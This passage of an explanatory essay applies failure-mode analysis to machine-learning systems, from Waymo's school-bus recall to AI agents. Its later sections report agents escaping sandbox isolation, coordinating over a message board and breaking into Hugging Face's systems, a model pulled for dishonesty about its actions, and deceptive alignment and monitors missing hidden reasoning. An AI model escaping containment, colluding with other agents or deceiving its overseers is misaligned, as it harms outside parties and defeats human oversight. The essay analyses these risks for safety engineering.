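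This works only if the physicians' mistakes are reasonably independent of the model's. A physician who has seen the model's marks may look less carefully at the rest of the scan. Mercolli and colleagues warn against relying on this safeguard alone, and suggest that hospitals also test the model regularly on their own images, including some they have deliberately corrupted.

They demonstrate why with a model that outlines the liver in X-ray scans. The model did well in ordinary tests. They then changed each pixel of a scan by a tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction increased the model's error:

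new pixel = old pixel ± ε

The scan looked almost the same to a person, but the model's outline of the liver was clearly worse. A hospital can use such images to learn how the model fails under extreme conditions, but not to work out the occurrence score.

### Three rows for a school-bus detector

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. Suppose a company runs 3,000 self-driving cars, each with a trained model that looks for these signals. An analyst could start with three rows, all with a severity of 10 because the car might hit a child:

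| Cause of a missed bus | How often? | Would anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error: staff marked buses with half-hidden stop arms as parked | Wrong labels: measurable. Missed buses: a guess | Perhaps, if different staff labelled the test images |
| Unfamiliar scene: low sun, and snow covering the lights | A guess | A guess |
| Camera fault: a broken cable | Known from the supplier's failure rate | Yes, the picture disappears |

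The camera's row is ordinary engineering. If the cable fails 50 times per billion hours and each car runs for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet can expect

50 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000 × 3,000 = 0.45

broken cables a year. Each would affect one car, which could detect the missing picture at once and pull over. A dirty lens is harder to detect because the picture gets worse gradually, but the car can compare it with an earlier picture from the same camera.

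The analyst can measure part of the labelling row. If a reviewer rechecks 1,000 labels and finds 20 wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. But nobody can calculate from this rate how many buses the model will miss. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but if all 20 involve half-hidden stop arms, the model may learn to drive past every such bus. And if the same staff labelled the test images under the same instructions, the test will count the model's mistake as a correct answer, so the same cause will produce the mistake and keep the test from detecting it.

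For the unfamiliar scene, the analyst can fill in little beyond the severity. Suppose the model correctly identifies all 3,000 stopped buses in a test. If the test buses are a fair sample of those the cars will meet, the company can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that its driverless taxis encounter thousands of school buses every week. At 5,000 encounters a week, one miss in 1,000 would mean five missed buses. The test also gives no information about scenes it did not include.

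These guesses make the ranking almost arbitrary. One engineer might score the unfamiliar scene 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, giving an RPN of 60, while another might score it 6 and 8, giving 480.

The severity alone is still a good reason to act. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) offers a flowchart for choosing a remedy. Its questions include whether ordinary code could handle the case instead of the model, whether the rest of the system could tolerate the failure, and whether the developers could fix it with more data or a different training procedure. For the half-hidden stop arms, they could correct the labels and retrain the model. For the unfamiliar scene, they could add a programmed rule that slows the car near any large yellow vehicle, whether or not the model detects flashing lights.

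### The Waymo recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car stopped at a side street in Atlanta, beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

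In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

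Waymo did not say in the report whether the new prediction method was a trained model, so the case may not be evidence about machine learning. But it still shows a weakness in the three rows for the detector. The cars were stopping or had already stopped for the buses, so an analyst who listed only ways to miss a bus would not have found the problem.

The analyst would have needed a row for a different function, "stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals". Anyone using the military's 1980 checklist would quickly have found the failure mode "moves off too soon". The cause would have been harder to find, because once the predictions changed, the analyst would have had to re-examine every feature that used them. The ML FMEA warns that connecting a model to other software can introduce failures, but the warning is too general to lead an analyst to school buses.

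The recall also differs from one for a mechanical defect. A poorly made steering joint might affect a few cars in a hundred, whereas Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the software defect. How often a car met the situation that triggered the defect varied, so engineers who think of the occurrence score as the chance that a car has a fault would be badly misled.

Those situations were rare for any one car but frequent across the fleet. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks from the broad release of the software in mid-September to the end of the repair on 17 November. At that rate of about one citation per 1.5 million miles, 100,000 miles of ordinary test driving would have had only about a 6% chance of producing one. The chance of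 seeing the behaviour was higher, because the police don't catch every violation. But engineers whose FMEA had a row for "moves off too soon" could have tested for it much more effectively by parking a school bus on a test track with its signals on and checking whether the car stayed stopped.

Software is also easier to change than steering joints, and Waymo updated every car within 12 days without calling any into a garage. But CBS News reports that Waymo received at least four more violations in Austin between the update and late January 2026.

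In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether the repair was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after the repair, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and the later incidents may have other causes.

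Waymo has also had recalls for more unusual scenes. Its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). They might also drive at speed through motorway roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Floods and roadworks are familiar enough that an analyst could easily have listed both. But in the flood case the car had detected the water, so an FMEA row about failing to recognise a flood would not have been enough.

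### Evidence that the method helps

People who manage the risks of machine learning seem to like the idea of FMEA but to be less confident that their employers would adopt it. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 of them, from six companies, between June and August 2022. The interviewees worked more on social and ethical risks, such as discrimination, than on crashes. The interviewer explained FMEA in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example, and then discussed it with them for about ten. None were experts in safety engineering, so the study records first impressions of FMEA, not experience with it.

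They valued the ordered steps, which gave structure to reviews that many of them had been improvising. They were good at naming failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds badly to postcodes in poorer areas, but doubted that they could name them all. They could divide a product into functions, or its development into steps, but could not divide up the model itself. Some wanted to know whether the effects column should list harm to users, the public or the company. They found probabilities particularly hard to estimate, and one researcher said it was often impossible to tell whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely.

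The other obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and reviewers who find a risk often lack the authority to make anyone fix it. One product manager said methods like FMEA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The Department of Defense had similar trouble with analysts who worked too far from the designers, but it could require the analysis in a contract.

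Rismani and colleagues then tried FMEA and STPA themselves on the development of text-to-image models. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they drew on interviews with experts and workshops with artists for both analyses. The FMEA produced a list of failure modes with risk priority numbers, and the STPA produced a list of unsafe control actions with matching safety requirements. The study is useful evidence that the methods can be applied to such models, but the same researcher led both analyses, so it can't show whether a different team would have found the same problems.

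No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether FMEA finds failures in a trained model that ordinary testing misses, so the most important evidence is missing. Schmitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had yet to demonstrate the benefits of the ML FMEA in practice. In their 2026 paper they call the method "proven" and describe uses in self-driving cars and humanoid robots. They list as contributions the new steps, the scoring criteria, a comparison with existing standards and lessons from several industries, but no measurement of the method against ordinary testing.

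Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. Two teams could spend the same number of hours on the same model, one doing an FMEA and the other running more tests. Researchers could then compare the failures each team listed with those that appear in use. Until someone does this, the case for FMEA rests mostly on its record with other products. On the basis of that record, CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends the method for finding risks in AI systems.

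### What transport standards ask for

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models. Developers have to set safety requirements for the model, control the quality of its data, analyse how it could fail, and assemble evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

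Schmitt and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for rigorous analysis of how developers build a model but doesn't prescribe a method. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, mentions FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on how to do one. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for acceptable training data and for models that can handle variations in their input. Schmitt and colleagues designed the ML FMEA partly to produce evidence for these documents, but a company can comply without it.

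Aviation has more to change, because its development assurance depends on tracing every requirement to the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* for trained models instead. Developers have to show that the model's data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will use it, and that it performs well on data it has not seen. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers models that assist people or work alongside them, but not models that act without human oversight. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal requirements.

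SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) for developing such models. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first edition focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service, because a model that kept changing in flight would no longer be the one the regulator had approved.

IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, followed by a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. The code mainly covers what the ship does, not how developers train its models. The owner has to define the conditions in which the ship may operate autonomously and the safe state it will enter if it can no longer do so. This resembles deciding in advance how much wind a vessel using dynamic positioning (DP) can work in and what to do when the wind exceeds that limit.

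### A monitor that can overrule the model

Engineers often deal with an unreliable model by adding a *runtime monitor*, a simpler program that checks the model's output during use and can override it. In *Machine Learning in Production*, a Carnegie Mellon University course, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) use a driverless train to teach students how to design for a model's mistakes. The train must not leave until all its doors are closed. A model could watch the doorways through a camera, while a switch on each door prevents the motor from starting until the door is shut. If the model wrongly reports a clear doorway, the train still can't leave with a door open. Engineers know how switches fail and can do an ordinary FMEA on them.

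A similar monitor for a car could use a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest object ahead, and brake if the car is about to get too close to stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / 2a

At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is 2.5 + 5.8 = 8.3 metres. The monitor does not have to recognise the object, so it can work even when the trained model has misclassified a child as a shadow.

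Waymo made a similar argument in its recall report, noting that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars drove past the buses, and that no collisions occurred. These systems do offer protection, but a car that needs 8.3 metres to stop cannot stop in time if a child runs out from behind the bus five metres ahead. The law makes drivers wait even when the road looks clear because a child could run out this way.

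A monitor that made the car wait would have to recognise a school bus and its stop arm. That would probably require another trained model, which might make the same mistakes. A radio transmitter on every bus would give the monitor a simple, independent signal, but Waymo doesn't own the buses. Engineers can therefore build a simple monitor much more easily for a rule about distances or doors than for a rule that depends on identifying an object.

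The monitor can also be wrong. If it brakes unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week will have 200 unnecessary stops a week, some with a lorry close behind. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. The monitor also needs a safe action to take. A train can stay in the station and a car can usually stop, though not on a level crossing, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. The monitor itself can have a latent failure, so the car has to test it regularly.

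Some companies use a person as the monitor. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

The car had correctly stopped, but the human assistant who was supposed to catch its mistakes gave it the wrong answer. An analyst could have listed "assistant gives the wrong answer" as a failure mode and proposed a rule that an assistant may tell a car to stop but can't release it while the car's software still detects a stop arm. The drawback is that a car could wait indefinitely behind a bus that has broken down with its stop arm out.

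## Hazard analysis for general-purpose models and agents

A school-bus detector has one task, and its developers know roughly where it will be used, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed task or setting. People may use the same model to summarise a contract and to repair a database. Companies also run these models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps and act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage before anyone has read its output.

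### Starting without a list of functions

A functional FMEA begins with a list of functions, but nobody can list every function of a general-purpose agent. The analyst can list the agent's tools instead. Suppose an office agent can read and edit files, search the web, send emails and make payments. The military's 1980 checklist still works for each tool. For example, the agent can send an email too early, fail to send it, or keep sending it.

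A worksheet that lists each of an agent's five tools separately is short, but harm may come from combining them. An agent that reads a confidential file and then emails a customer may leak a secret, even though each action is harmless by itself. In a task of ten steps, with one tool used per step, there are 5¹⁰ possible sequences of tools, or almost ten million, not counting the choice of file or customer.

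Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no component, examined alone, seems to have failed.

Other researchers have compiled lists of observed failures. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on 13,602 problem reports and code changes from 40 software projects and examines 385 faults in detail. The failures rarely stayed within one component. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems into 14 failure modes. An analyst can use such lists to avoid repeating known mistakes, but a more capable agent or one with new tools may fail in ways that no earlier agent could.

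### A worksheet for agents

Pan and colleagues call their table of 12 failure modes an AI-FMEA. They assign each mode to one or more of four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. For example, a wrong prediction is a component failure, retrying a failed step without limit is a loop failure, and acting without permission is a conduct failure.

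For each failure mode, the analysis lists typical causes, signs that could reveal it, and controls. An "unsafe action", for example, can result from excessive permissions or a mistaken target. The developer can watch for attempts to delete things, require a person to confirm each deletion, and make sure deletions can be undone.

The table has no columns for effects, severity or occurrence, so a developer can use it as a checklist but not to decide what to fix first. The omission is understandable, because the effect of a failure depends on what the agent can access. If an agent deletes the wrong file, someone might lose a draft, or a hospital might lose its patient records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) does rate the severity of agent failures, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

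Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does. They warn that a few violations may be far worse than the rest. Suppose each violation has a 99.9% chance of costing $10 and a 0.1% chance of costing $10 million. The average cost is then about $10,010. But a developer who studies 1,000 violations has a 37% chance of seeing none that cost $10 million, and would then estimate the average at $10.

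*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses FMEA's severity classes to sort alarms from a system that is already running. The test system read bundles of business documents to find debts a company had left out of its accounts. It was an early version with known defects, and the researchers planted errors in some of the documents. In 220 runs, the monitors produced 10,210 findings rated marginal and 243 rated critical. Fixed rules sent only the critical findings to a person, reducing the number to investigate by a factor of 43.

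However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together hid the difference. Boston and colleagues conclude that developers should look for such defects first. The severity ratings also cannot reflect errors that the monitors missed, so a serious accounting mistake could have gone unnoticed among the marginal findings.

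### Losing control without a broken part

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code inside the company that develops them. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected FMEA because they considered it less suited to dangers that emerge from interactions, and applied three other methods to a typical AI company they reconstructed from public documents.

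The first, *system-theoretic early concept analysis* (STECA), looks for gaps in a plan for controlling a system. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps in companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws. For example, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. They also name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. A company may have filled these gaps privately, but an outsider cannot check.

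The second method was STPA, in which analysts look for ways a command could be unsafe. One scenario it produced was a safety team stopping an agent too late, possibly because the alarm waited in a queue or managers needed time to approve the shutdown. An FMEA row for "stop command fails" could miss this scenario, because the command works when it arrives.

The third, the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Suppose agents write more code each month while the number of reviewers stays the same, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and managers grant more exceptions to the permission rules. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the reviews, alarms and permissions. An FMEA analyst who gives each protection its own row might count the other two as backups, even though pressure to work faster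 is weakening all three.

A new model can also suddenly make the protections obsolete, because the company tuned its monitors to the old model. Even a careful reviewer may be less independent than the company thinks, because the agent's explanation comes with its code and shapes what the reviewer expects to find.

Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank these dangers because the public record contains neither the frequencies nor the consequences they would need. They also accept that other analysts would have produced a different list. Long lists are becoming easier to produce. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes a language model consider every way each command could be unsafe. It listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, and someone still has to decide which of them matter.

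### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

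METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

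An analyst could have covered much of the incident with three rows:

| Function | Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents offline and apart | Lets them make contact | Agents reached each other and the internet through an internal service that their sandboxes shared |
| Give the agent a task it can finish or abandon | The task has no solution | Agents kept trying, and took greater risks |
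| Warn someone who can stop the test | The warning goes no further | One team saw early signs in May, but the leaders who handled a related fault in July did not know how serious they were |

The analyst could have written the first row without knowing how a language model works internally. Pan and colleagues' "evaluation-containment failure" is an even closer match, but they wrote it after the incident, which they cite as an example. The analyst would also have had to rate the severity correctly. An analyst who described the effect as "agent cheats on a test" would have rated it far lower than one who considered the effect on outside companies, much as Boeing underrated the effect of a false sensor reading.

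OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. An analyst who considered one weakness at a time would probably have missed the combination. It would have been safer to assume that agents could take over the shared service completely, and then ask what else would keep them from reaching the internet. OpenAI has since built controls so that one compromised service alone cannot give agents access. Aircraft designers follow the same principle when they ensure that no single failure is catastrophic.

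The evidence is clearest for the second row. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

As for the third row, Carlucci and colleagues had noticed in June that public frameworks didn't say who could pause a model. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged roughly 280 messages and files in those 30 minutes.

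### Why 1,200 copies are not 1,200 safeguards

Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes the attack mainly to an internal OpenAI model and only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose that the conditions for an attack (unsolvable tasks, a way to communicate and no effective monitor) occur together in one test in 100, and that an agent in those conditions joins 58% of the time. With 1,200 agents, about 700 would join in that one test and none in the other 99, so each agent would join in 0.58% of tests on average. An analyst who used that average and assumed that agents act independently would expect about seven to join in any test, and would consider 700 practically impossible.

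Copies of a model share whatever behaviours it learned in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The agents also shared a network, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Using different models would not have removed this dependence, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

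The copies did not all behave alike. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board, so the 58% applies only to those that did. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because isolation fails as soon as any agent gets out.

OpenAI's later measurements also show that a failure rate means little unless its setting is specified. The company had run the test without many of the protections it gives customers. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A rate of one attack in 10,000 tasks under customer conditions could therefore correspond to more than one in 100 in the test.

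The cause column is still incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Deceptive alignment as a failure mode

Touzet and colleagues apply FMECA to a danger that is much harder to observe. In *deceptive alignment*, a model appears to share its developers' aims during training and testing but pursues other goals when it can. Their example fills a row like this:

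| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The training that should make the model follow people's wishes |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment |
| Cause | Training rewards answers that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | Harmful actions that nobody requested, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but non-zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

Here "extremely low" means that the problem is very hard to detect, for which a carmaker would enter a 10.

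A failure mode is usually defined as something observable, so deceptive alignment counts as a cause, because nobody can observe a model's aims from outside. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same distinction in its instructions for an AI judge, which should write "modified the wrong file" rather than "failed to understand the task". An observable version of the row would be "respects its permissions in tests but exceeds them in use". Deception could cause that, but so could unfamiliar inputs or weaker safeguards, and each would need a different remedy.

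For the occurrence column, Carlucci and colleagues point out that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, and consider tests of how models tend to behave too immature to supply a number. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts for a probability and updating it as evidence arrives. If the experts start with probability p, and each test has a chance q of exposing a deceptive model, then after n independent tests without a warning sign the probability is

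p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

Suppose p is 1% and the developer runs 1,000 tests, none of which finds deception. If each test had a 1% chance of exposing it, the probability falls to about 1 in 2.3 million. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability falls only to 0.91%. So if detection is "extremely low", a thousand clean tests are almost no evidence that occurrence is low.

Developers can estimate q from exercises like Anthropic's, in which testers look for a planted flaw, but such a flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

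Developers can also have a second program monitor the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the estimate was made with hindsight, for agents that often wrote openly about what they were doing. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Monitors may do much worse with a model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning.

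The incident is also weak evidence of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would behave well in tests and badly in use, but these models behaved worse in the test than they probably would have under customer conditions.

Tests can still catch some deception, though testers can't tell from what they catch how much they miss. OpenAI abandoned the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not always honest about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

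The honest entry for occurrence is therefore "unknown", but the severity alone is a reason to limit what the model can reach.

### What AI companies publish instead

AI companies' closest equivalents to an FMEA's list of failures are capability thresholds and *system cards*, which companies publish with a model to report its abilities and test results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies require tests of what a model can do, and they set conditions for halting development if protections are inadequate.

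Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk itself. A test may show that a model can break into computers, but not which barrier would fail first, who would notice or what damage would follow. Tests before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

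The scope of the analysis also matters. The assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The model behind most of the July attack was a research-only model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its most advanced models. This is closer to the written reasons on NASA's critical items list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability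 brings complexity that is hard to predict.

The guidelines would correct several faults of the Shuttle's list. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause the affected training. NASA's case for keeping the booster joint had no such independent challenge and was not updated.

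The reviewers with a veto are senior OpenAI staff, who may face the same pressure to continue that NASA's managers faced. Auditors could check the safety case, but the duty to publish covers investigations of serious incidents, so outsiders might never learn which risks OpenAI had knowingly accepted. A safety case can also be well argued and still omit a failure. Touzet and colleagues want developers to model possible accidents first and use the results in the safety case.

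OpenAI has also moved closer to the remaining outputs of an FMEA, which are a search for single points of failure and proof by testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes four layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its sandboxes.

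These exercises resemble a ship's proving trials, but ship engineers also cause failures one at a time and compare each result with a written prediction. OpenAI could do the same by switching off one layer of containment in a closed test network and checking whether the other layers still contain the agents. It would have to repeat the trial for each more capable model, because the new model may escape a sandbox that contained its predecessor.

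Companies may eventually have to meet a common standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed levels of ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.
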